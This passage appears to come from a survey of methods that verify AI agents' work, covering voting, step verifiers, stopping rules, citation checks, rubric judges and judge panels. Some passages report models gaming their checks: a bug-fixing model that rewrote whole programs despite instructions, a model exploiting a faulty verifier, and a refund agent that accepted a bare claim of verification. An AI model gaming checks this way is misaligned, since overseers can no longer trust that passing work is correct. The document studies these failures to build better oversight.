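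Suppose a task asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final report. A majority vote would choose the wrong figure, but the version history shows that the final report replaced the draft. All three attempts also give the amount in dollars when it should be in euros. Because they agree on the currency, only a check of the source reveals this error.

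Errors of the second kind are common. On one benchmark, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

VeriHarness scored higher than a single attempt. The gain was 6.4 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the work and 6.2 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. The comparison favors VeriHarness because its ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, before any checking. But the extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since VeriHarness also chose better than voting or a model judge given the same attempts. A verifier with the same tools but without the two-part procedure achieved only about half the improvement from choosing an attempt.

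It is less clear how much a different model adds when both reviewers only read the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The study is also small, and Song could not confirm that the records of one set of reviews were unedited model output and excluded that set.

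The evidence available to a reviewer therefore seems to matter more than who the reviewer is. If a controller can make only one improvement to a self-check, it should give the reviewer a way to run the work or consult the source data. A fresh context and a different model are also useful, particularly when the reviewer would otherwise share the agent's misunderstanding.

### Checking only some of the steps

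A review at the end comes too late to stop an agent from wasting effort on a bad idea. The controller could check every action before it runs, but that could mean dozens of checks on one issue. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Verifier*, tested a system that first decides which actions are worth checking.

Before the agent runs an action, a small model with 4 billion parameters scores it from 0 to 1. If the score meets a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives, the small model scores all the candidates, and the controller runs the highest-scoring one. The score is a prediction, not an objective check, because the action hasn't run yet.

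To train the small model, the researchers took steps from successful runs by stronger agents and collected several possible actions for each step. They ran every action, and GPT-5.6 scored the actions using the results. The small model learned to predict both the results and the scores without seeing the results.

The table gives the results for the agent MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

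| Method | Steps with alternatives compared | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0% | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| SWE-Verifier | 3.43% | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Untrained small model, selected steps | 12.61% | 76.93% | 1.20 |
| Untrained small model, every step | 100% | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 checks itself at every step | 100% | 75.27% | 3.35 |

The 1.73-point gain is only slightly larger than the 1.40-point variation between repeated runs without checking. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a similar gain, from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The cost figures exclude the small model, although it has to score every proposed action.

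Checking every step costs more because the agent has to write several candidates each time. Runs were shorter, with MiniMax-M2.7 taking 38.5 steps instead of 46.4 when it checked itself, but this saved far less than the extra candidates cost.

Checking every step can also make the agent's choices worse. On 202 issues, one trained version of the small model raised the success rate from 68.48% to 72.28% when it intervened at 0.47% of steps, but success fell to 67.16% when it intervened at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model learned from actions that differed clearly, while an agent's own alternatives are often nearly the same. It could recognize a bad action but not reliably choose between two similar ones, so each unnecessary comparison risked replacing a good action with a worse one.

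Another problem arises when the agent knows about the verifier. In a version where the agent had to propose three deliberately different actions for the verifier to choose from, success fell from 75.5% to 70.2%. The agent's behaviour changed most early on, as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

An earlier trial suggests that comparing alternatives matters most when the agent is about to declare itself finished. Comparing them only at that point gave 76.6% success and affected 4% of steps. Comparing them at every fifth step gave 75.0%, and not checking gave 75.5%. Differences this small could be chance, since the two results with checking each come from a single run through the benchmark, while the result without checking is an average of three.

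### When to stop checking

Many agents already do a lot of checking after their work is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step of an agent's run and later tested each version with the benchmark's hidden tests. In successful runs, a median of 36% of steps came after the first correct patch for GPT-6 Luna, and 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the models and benchmarks, agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps on verification.

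In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. Some further checking is still reasonable because the agent can't see the hidden tests, and checking may also lead it to fix faults that those tests miss.

A controller has no access to the hidden tests either, but it can use the agent's own test results to decide when to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried a rule that submits a patch once it has passed the agent's chosen tests twice without changing in between. On 386 new runs, the rule cut cost by 23% and lowered the share of issues solved by 1.0 percentage point. The experiment could not rule out a loss of more than two points.

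The effect of such a rule on the success rate is

change in success rate = −r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have changed the patch later, and δ is the share of those changes that would have repaired the patch minus the share that would have broken it. Suppose a rule stops 60% of runs and δ is 20%. The rule loses 1.2 percentage points if the agent would have changed its patch in 10% of the stopped runs, and 4.8 points if it would have done so in 40%.

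The real results followed this pattern. With the same model, the rule lost 0.3 points in a controller where 10% of stopped runs would have gone on to change the patch, and 2.8 points in one where 40% would have. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped. A developer can measure r and u from ordinary logs and needs labelled work only for δ.

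Stopping is safe only if the patch that passed is the one the agent submits. Zou and colleagues describe four runs on one issue in which the agent repaired a parser, regenerated a file that the parser needs and saw its tests pass. In two of them, the agent later restored the old version of the file while cleaning up, submitted a patch that lacked the regenerated version and failed. A controller can catch this without calling a model by applying the submitted patch to a clean copy of the repository and running the tests there.

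## Why some tasks have no objective check, and which parts can still be checked

A controller can test a patch by running it, but it can't test a forecast, a design or a piece of advice that way. People often call such tasks "unverifiable", but the word covers five different situations, and each needs a different response from the controller.

Some answers can be checked only later. Anyone can grade a forecast about next year's election, for example, but only after the vote. Until then, the controller has to act on a provisional verdict, so it should save the forecast with its evidence and grade both when the result is known.

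A question may have a definite answer that takes a lot of time or money to find. A laboratory could test whether a proposed drug binds to its target, but perhaps not for each of a thousand candidates. The controller should run quick, cheap checks first and save slow or expensive tests for work that passes them, especially where a mistake would do the most harm. Even when checking only requires reading, an expert can need hours to verify one claim in a research report, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact*. Their checking agent searches the literature, so it can't settle a question that only a new experiment would answer.

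The agent may lack the information it needs to check its answer. If a user writes "book the usual hotel", the user knows which hotel that is, but the agent may have no record of it. Escalating to a stronger model wouldn't help, so the controller should have the agent ask the user.

Competent people may judge the same work by different standards. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two models grade how important various details were to a clinical note. The models' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but that test used a different pair of models and different details. Before a controller requests a verdict on such work, someone has to decide whose standard applies and write it down. Otherwise, a retry may only replace one reviewer's preferences with another's.

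Finally, the answer may depend on values, such as when a hospital must choose between paying for one costly treatment or many cheap ones. Evidence can show what each choice would do, but not how to weigh the results. Agreement among several models wouldn't settle this either. The agent can check the facts and set out the options, but the controller should pass the decision to a person with the authority to make it.

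One task can contain several of these situations, so the controller should classify each part separately instead of labelling the whole task unverifiable.

### Checks that can reject but not approve

Many tasks without a full check still have necessary conditions, which every correct answer must meet. A gate that tests these conditions can reject work that fails them, but it can't approve the rest, which may still be wrong.

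Such a gate passes all correct work, so its true accept rate is 1, but it may pass a lot of wrong work too. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and the gate passes half of its wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the gate rejects 200, all of them wrong. It passes 800, of which 200 are wrong, so the precision of a pass is 0.75. The controller can safely act on a rejection by asking for another attempt. After a pass, it should run the next check or, if there isn't one, return the work with a list of what remains unchecked.

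Other gates are conclusive only when the work passes. When a rebuilt game function matches the original byte for byte, the controller can accept it, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the function is wrong.

Forecasts also have to meet certain conditions to be correct. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one number is wrong, and a program can detect this long before the election. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds checks from ten such rules. Another of these rules is that the probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one.

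The size of an inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model's answers vary a little between runs, so a pair of forecasts that should add up to 100% fails only if it is at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. A pair of 89% and 1% also misses 100% by ten points, but it counts as more than five times as inconsistent because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. A model that answered 50% to both questions would pass without knowing anything about the election.

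Among 2024 models, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some consistency rules. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy certain rules, the forecasts became no more accurate, and the gain in consistency didn't carry over to other rules. A controller should therefore send inconsistent forecasts back for more work rather than just change the numbers until they add up, which would remove the warning without improving the forecast.

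### Using checks that arrive late

To grade a forecast fairly, the controller needs a record that nobody can change after the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, stores the question, the time, every search and its result, and the final probability. On a scheduled date, it looks up the outcome and scores the forecast.

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) applies a similar idea to business plans. A model proposes plans and extracts evidence, but a program with fixed formulas calculates the ranking. This makes the ranking reproducible, though it can still be wrong. In a pilot with 21 start-ups from 2012–2014, the probability that a successful company ranked above an unsuccessful one was 0.76. The 95% interval ran from 0.47 to 0.98, so the ranking may have been no better than chance.

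Testing a model's forecasts on old cases can overstate its skill, because its training data may include the outcomes. This may be why a model judge in the pilot scored 0.76 when it was given the companies' names and 0.68 when the names were hidden. With so few cases, however, the difference could also be chance.

Outcomes that arrive late can still be used to correct the judge that a controller relies on in the meantime. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this with short programs, using the result of running each program as the real outcome. They trained a simple verifier to score programs from their text alone, then used it to pick the best of many candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the verifier's scores for its picks kept rising, but the picks' real scores peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, compared with 0.83 when the choice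 depended on running the programs.

In a separate experiment, a language model was trained against a learned verifier. With a fixed verifier, the model's real performance fell by 90%. Continually refitting the verifier on a small stream of real outcomes made performance six times as high as with the fixed one. Refitting it on a model judge's labels, with the same budget, worked less well, so the benefit came from the real outcomes and not just from updating. These experiments were small, and their outcomes were available immediately. If outcomes took a year to arrive, the verifier would run uncorrected for that year.

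Late outcomes can also mislead if failures become known sooner than successes. Suppose an agent forecasts which companies will survive for two years. Failures become known throughout the period, but survival only at the end, so after six months every company with a known outcome has failed. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its statistical guarantee holds despite delays if their length is unrelated to the outcomes. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) makes a similar assumption for human reviews that come back late while a system keeps working. A developer could avoid the problem with the company forecasts by waiting the full two years and then grading them all together.

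### Checking a research briefing

Suppose a city asks an agent for a briefing on whether lower speed limits reduce injuries. In one sentence, the agent writes that injuries in a nearby town fell 25%, from 240 to 180, in the two years after the town lowered its limit. The agent quotes and links to the town's report. The table shows what a controller can check and what it should do about each problem.

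| Check | Problem | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The link resolves | The site timed out or blocked the request | Run the check again, then ask someone with access |
| The link resolves | The page doesn't exist | Go back to the search for sources |
| The quoted words occur in the source | They don't | Retry, with the closest passage attached |
| The sums recompute | The stated percentage is wrong | Retry, with the calculated figure attached |
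| The dates agree | The report covers a different period | Go back to the search for sources |
| The source supports the claim | A judge finds that it doesn't | Correct the citation, or rewrite or remove the claim |
| The selection of evidence is fair | No program can decide this | Give a person the briefing and a list of findings it leaves out |

The checks on links, quotations, sums and dates are one-sided gates, so a briefing that passes them only moves on to the next check. A briefing could pass them all and still cite only the four studies that found fewer injuries, leaving out two that found no change.

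*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations that 14 models gave when answering research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a relevant page, but the sources supported only 39–77% of the claims.

More searching reduced the share of claims that the sources supported. For GPT-5.4, that share fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. At least 92% of links worked at every limit, so a gate that checked only links would have missed the decline.

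A model decided whether each source supported the claim, after people had reviewed 50–100 of its judgments. The method assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have tested some claims against sources that weren't cited for them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. The exact level of support depends on the models and the method, and newer models may do better. But a working link is clearly weak evidence that a claim is right.

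### Splitting a long answer into claims

To check whether sources support a long answer, a system usually splits the answer into single claims, finds evidence for each one, and asks a model whether the evidence supports it. The splitting is fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 were impossible to understand without the surrounding text.

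Checking the claims is harder. The table compares the accuracy of several methods.

| Method | Evidence | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older claim checkers, using GPT-4.1 | Short extracts from web searches | 52.5–58.5% | Negligible |
| General research agents, using GPT-4.1 | Web research | 68.3–69.1% | $0.18–0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | Full documents from web searches | 83.4% | $1.16 |
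| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Full documents from web searches | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | Full documents from web searches | 87.2% | Not reported |
| AtomCite, using three different models | The page that the answer cites | 93.0–93.7% | Not comparable |

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, an agent that checks research reports. It reads the whole report to understand a claim, searches for relevant documents, and runs follow-up queries on each document for details that a summary might omit. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. The older checkers often labelled a claim unsupported because they hadn't found the right passage.

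With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval passed 88% of supported claims and, judging from its published scores, between a fifth and a quarter of unsupported ones. Checking a 300-claim report one claim at a time would cost about $350, compared with $63 in groups of ten. A controller could check all the claims in groups, then recheck the important ones individually.

These results may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because experts had seen its verdicts and evidence when they revised the benchmark's labels. On two older benchmarks created without it, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 82–85% of the time.

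The same study had specialists with PhD-level training check claims in their own fields. They knew that some of the claims were tests with known answers, but not which ones. They were right on 60.8% of the test claims at first, and on 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing agents' verdicts and evidence. In the first of these rounds, every mistake the experts corrected was on a claim that the agent had judged correctly, so a second look alone doesn't explain the improvement. When a controller passes a claim to a person, it should include the evidence it has found.

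AtomCite has an easier task, because the answer already names the page that should support each claim. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, have a model check both the page's text and its image, since support may lie in a table or a stamp that text recognition misses. Nearby pages can suggest a correction but can't make a wrong citation pass. A fixed rule then turns each verdict into a route:

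- If the cited page supports the claim, keep it.
- If only a nearby page supports it, correct the page number.
- If neither does, remove the claim.
- If the text and the image conflict, keep the claim and flag it.

On documents with planted errors, this raised the share of correct citations from 34% to 87–90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. The accuracy figures leave out cases where the text and the image conflicted.

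Splitting a claim into parts can also go too far. If a minister opened the new bridge in 2021 and the mayor opened another in 2018, the claim "The mayor opened the new bridge in 2021" is false, but articles about the two openings would give each of its parts some support. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested a method that rigidly divides claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. With one small model, accuracy on a fact-checking benchmark fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the extracted evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Wherever splitting had reduced accuracy, this check recovered about half of the loss on average. A controller can use the parts to find evidence, but it should base its verdict on the whole claim.

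### Looking for what an answer leaves out

A briefing can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) gives the example of a company that credits its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it recorded sales too early. *RCMN* (2026) found that models often recognize how a misleading message is likely to affect readers but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when that depends on missing information.

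Fox and colleagues measured this weakness in notes that AI systems write from medical consultations. They compared correct notes with versions that contained one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs gave the flawed note a lower score 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. A missing fact leaves no text for a judge to examine, and the judges scored those notes lower only 50–63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining eight verdicts didn't make the judges usable.

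A better method is to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that were missing a fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which did all the steps in a single model call, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the omissions, and they did worst when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

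The controller could do the same with the speed-limit briefing by having a model list the main findings of every study the agent retrieved. Comparing the list with the briefing would show that the briefing omits two studies that found no change. But the list would not include studies the agent never found, because search results, unlike the transcript of a consultation, are not a complete record. A person would also have to decide whether omitting the two studies was unfair, since there may have been a good reason, such as poor data.

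### Dividing the conditions between programs and a judge

Lean4Agent, the system by Wang and colleagues that checks an agent's plan before it runs, can also check the log afterwards. The check of the plan assumes that each step will produce what it promises if it receives the right inputs. The check of the log tests whether this happened, and gives each condition to one of three verifiers:

- Lean checks conditions with an exact definition, such as whether data fits a schema.
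- Ordinary programs check conditions that Lean can't decide, such as whether a web address responds.
- A model judge handles conditions that exist only in words, such as whether the log contains enough evidence that a fix is complete.

Across the 12 plans in the main experiments, Lean or an ordinary program could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, which left 158 (11%) for the judge. A model had written the conditions, and a manual review found mistakes in 36. Most of the 36 were too lenient, but correcting them didn't change which plans passed.

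Programs can check a large share of the conditions, but they aren't all equally important. Whether a fix is complete may matter more than dozens of conditions about the form of the data.

The experiments also suggest that a judge shouldn't do all the checking. The judge, GPT-5.5, gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to three software plans that had passed the Lean checks, and 4, 5 and 8 to three that had failed. Yet the plans that passed solved 58% of issues on average, compared with 43% for those that failed. On questions about AI papers, the judge's scores mostly agreed with the Lean checks.

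Salesforce, a maker of business software, similarly separates facts from subjective choices. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes an early customer refund agent. An engineer testing it typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. In the newer design, the refund step can't begin until a verification function returns success, so the model doesn't decide whether the customer is verified. It still decides how to word a friendly request for an order number.

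Mui recommends asking how much subjectivity each step can tolerate. Checking a customer's identity can tolerate none, while choosing the tone of a question can tolerate a lot. Salesforce doesn't report how much this reduced errors, but the principle is easy to apply because a developer only has to go through the workflow one step at a time.

### When the checkable part displaces what matters

If a controller enforces only what a program can check, the agent may meet those conditions but do worse on everything else. The clearest evidence comes from training. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to fix bugs and rewarded it only for passing tests. The model became more accurate but learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to rewrite everything. A fix like this is harder for a programmer to review.

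They then added a second model that learned to tell human fixes from the first model's fixes. The reward became the test result (1 or 0) multiplied by the estimated probability that a person had written the fix, so a fix that failed the tests got no reward, however human it looked. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human edits. On a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty verifier, the combined reward raised accuracy from 20% to 60%, while a model trained on the verifier alone learned to exploit the fault.

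A developer who noticed the large rewrites could have added a gate that limits the size of an edit. Human examples are more useful for qualities nobody has thought to list. But they can pass on people's bad habits, and they exist only for work people have already done well.

Displacement is probably weaker when a gate only checks finished work, but repeated attempts still favour whatever passes. For example, an agent that must remove every unsupported claim can pass by claiming very little. Qian and colleagues therefore report both the share of citations that are correct and how many correct claims survive. Dey and Collomosse likewise report accuracy alongside the share of "supported" verdicts that the evidence justifies, because a system could raise that share simply by giving fewer such verdicts.

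A controller can also show what remains unchecked by reporting each verdict separately. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) warns that passing automatic checks doesn't guarantee that a response is safe, fair or appropriate. Calling the speed-limit briefing "verified" would be misleading, so the controller could instead report that the links, quotations, sums and dates passed, that a judge found support for each claim, and that nobody has yet reviewed the choice of studies.

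## Model judges and written rubrics as substitutes

When no program can check part of an agent's work, the controller can ask a judge about it. The form of the question affects how reliable the verdict is and how the controller can use it.

The simplest way to use a model judge is to ask it to score the whole answer, for example from 1 to 10. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues note in *Compute as Teacher* (2026) that such scores can change with the wording of the prompt and tend to favour long or fluent answers. A score also gives the agent nothing specific to correct.

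A judge can instead compare two answers and choose the better one, which removes the need to decide what a score of 7 means. The controller can use comparisons to choose among attempts but not to decide whether the winner is acceptable, because even the best attempt may be bad. Judges may also favour an answer because of its position, so the controller should run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Comparing every pair of eight attempts this way takes 56 calls.

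With a rubric, the judge answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor. A failed criterion identifies the fault, so the controller can send that criterion back to the agent. Some systems show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single number, which doesn't identify the fault.

Whether comparisons or scores work best depends on how much the criteria leave to opinion. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small model, one on a judge's comparisons and the other on its scores. In creative writing, where a typical criterion is whether the story has a clear plot, the version trained on comparisons beat the original model 73.9% of the time, and the version trained on scores beat it 55.7% of the time. In health advice, where a criterion might be whether a reply lists every side effect of a treatment,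 the two versions improved by 14.6% and 13.4% respectively.

A model judge's rubric scores can conflict with its comparisons. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 out of 100, versus 40.8 for the original's).

### How a reference answer helps

A judge with a reference answer mostly has to match two texts, while a judge without one must first work out what a good answer would contain. A developer can also turn the reference into a rubric. Jayalath and colleagues cite an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards, that did this and produced better training rewards than direct scoring.

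An agent at work rarely has a reference answer, so Jayalath and colleagues have the model build a substitute, called a pseudo-reference. The model first writes several answers to the same question. A frozen copy of the original model reconciles them into a new answer, then lists at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it. A separate judge checks each of the first answers against the list, and the share of criteria an answer meets becomes its reward in training.

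The answer combined from several attempts differed from the majority answer on 5–15% of questions and could be right even when it disagreed with every attempt. After training, a single answer from the model was at least as good as a combined one and took a ninth of the computation.

A pseudo-reference is still the model's opinion, though. It can settle points on which the attempts differ, but a mistake they all share will probably become a criterion. Such mistakes were common in the office tasks described earlier.

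A real reference has the opposite risk, because the judge may reject a good answer for differing from it, just as many SWE-Gym tests rejected reasonable fixes that differed from the original developer's. Criteria should therefore describe what any good answer needs, not how the reference provides it.

### From a rubric to a route

Jayalath and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to manage mildly high blood pressure. One reply meets four of the five criteria in their rubric and fails the other because it gives a definitive diagnosis. In training, this reply earns a reward of 0.8.

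A controller that accepted anything above 0.75 would send the reply to the user. Averages suit training, where the model only has to learn which answers are better, but a kind tone doesn't make up for an unfounded diagnosis. The developer should decide in advance which criteria are required and which are advisory. One reasonable division is:

| Criterion | Verdict | Role | What the controller does |
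|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's symptoms | Met | Advisory | Nothing |
| Suggests changes to diet and exercise | Met | Required | Nothing |
| Recommends seeing a healthcare provider | Met | Required | Nothing |
| Avoids a definitive diagnosis | Not met | Required | Returns the reply for revision |
| Uses an empathetic tone | Met | Advisory | Nothing |

Before returning the reply to the agent, the controller can have the judge quote the sentence that contains the diagnosis and use a text search to confirm that the sentence is there, so that the agent doesn't have to fix a fault the judge made up. The agent then gets the failed criterion and the quotation. After the revision, the judge checks every required criterion again, because the agent may have deleted the advice to see a doctor along with the diagnosis. If the reply still fails at the retry limit, the controller passes the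 conversation to a clinician or abstains.

Had only the tone failed, the controller could have asked for one revision and then accepted the reply either way.

The reply could meet all five criteria and still be unsafe, because a rubric can cover only the faults that the person or model who wrote it thought of. If the user had also mentioned chest pain and the reply ignored it, none of the five criteria would catch the omission.

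### How often a judge is right about one criterion

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured this with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 criteria, each paired with a piece of AI work and a human label for whether the work meets it. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and the other 843 concern coding agents' logs, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the criteria. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

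The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. If τ and f are measured on single criteria, balanced accuracy is (τ + 1 − f)/2, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
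| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The best model judges were about as accurate as the people, and newer models may do better. But Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that depended on taste or missing information, or that combined several conditions. The results therefore apply to clear criteria, and accuracy would probably be lower with a rubric for judging whether a report is insightful.

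Coding logs are harder to judge because the evidence is scattered. To decide whether an agent followed a rule about tools, the judge may have to inspect every tool call in the log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning but 72.1% on criteria about tools. A developer who chose a judge by its overall score would miss this difference.

When the judges failed, they mostly either accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added requirements that weren't in it. In one case, a coding agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secrets and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused by citing the rule by name. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, but the judge answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret.

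A judge can also be strict on one kind of work and lenient on another. When judging coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while in research reports it tended to accept partial reasoning. Its false accept rate on one kind of work therefore poorly predicts its rate on another.

Small error rates add up when a rubric has several required criteria. Suppose a rubric has five, and a judge assesses each one correctly 89.4% of the time, whether or not the work meets it, with independent errors. Work that meets all five criteria then gets five passes only 57% of the time, so the controller would send back 43% of it. Work that misses one criterion gets five passes 7% of the time.

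The controller could send each failed criterion to a second judge and pass the criterion if that judge passes it. If the second judge is independent and equally accurate, good work would now pass about 95% of the time, but work that misses one criterion would pass 19% of the time. That trade-off is worthwhile for a criterion about tone but not for one about diagnosis.

Peng and colleagues also tested common ways of running a judge, on a fifth of the benchmark with six models:

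- Asking about several criteria in one call made little difference for research reports. For coding logs, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more.
- Instructing the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one judge may harm another.
- Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge helped, mostly on coding logs. Nearly all of the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

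### Judging which research is worth doing

Some questions are hard to break into clear criteria. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. It uses agreement with experienced researchers as the standard, because nobody can yet directly measure how much such research would achieve.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the labels on these pairs an estimated 77% of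 the time.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this is only narrowly better than chance. None of the other models clearly beat chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, but didn't consistently help the others. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some models. With examples, models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

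Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the rubric included a warning against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

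People found the task hard too. Before the discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only when they were strongly confident and judged after the discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore describes clear cases rather than the ordinary choice between two proposals.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The schedule supports this, since the researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A model that did deeper research might disagree with these labels and be right, but a controller has no evidence that the model is right until someone carries out the proposed projects.

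### When a panel of judges helps

If one judge is unreliable, the controller can ask several and follow the majority. This makes the verdict more consistent, but it also makes a wrong answer more likely to pass when each judge is more likely to accept it than reject it. If each judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine independent verdicts accepts it about 10% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time.

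Iyengar works out when this lowers the precision of a pass. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a single verdict accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k verdicts accepts. In the precision formula, these shares take the place of τ and f, and for a given agent only the ratio of Fₖ to Tₖ matters. Going from one verdict to k therefore lowers precision exactly when

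Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

that is, when voting multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.6 and each correct one with probability 0.95. Taking the majority of three independent votes raises these probabilities to 0.648 and 0.993, increases of 8% and 4.5%, so if half of all answers are correct, precision falls from 61.3% to 60.5%. If the judge instead accepts correct answers with probability 0.7, voting raises that to 0.784, a 12% increase, and precision rises from 53.8% to 54.7%. Voting lets through more wrong answers in both cases, so a higher false accept rate alone doesn't show that a panel is harmful.

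Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with verdicts drawn at random from eight model judges. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Nine verdicts compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Precision of a pass by question | Lower on 61% of questions | Higher on 86% of questions |
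| Average precision of a pass | About 72% either way | From 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in questions solved | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each misjudged by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly repeated their shared mistakes. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes differed enough for the majority to correct many of them, and the gain rose from 1.2 points with four attempts to 4.8 points with 64.

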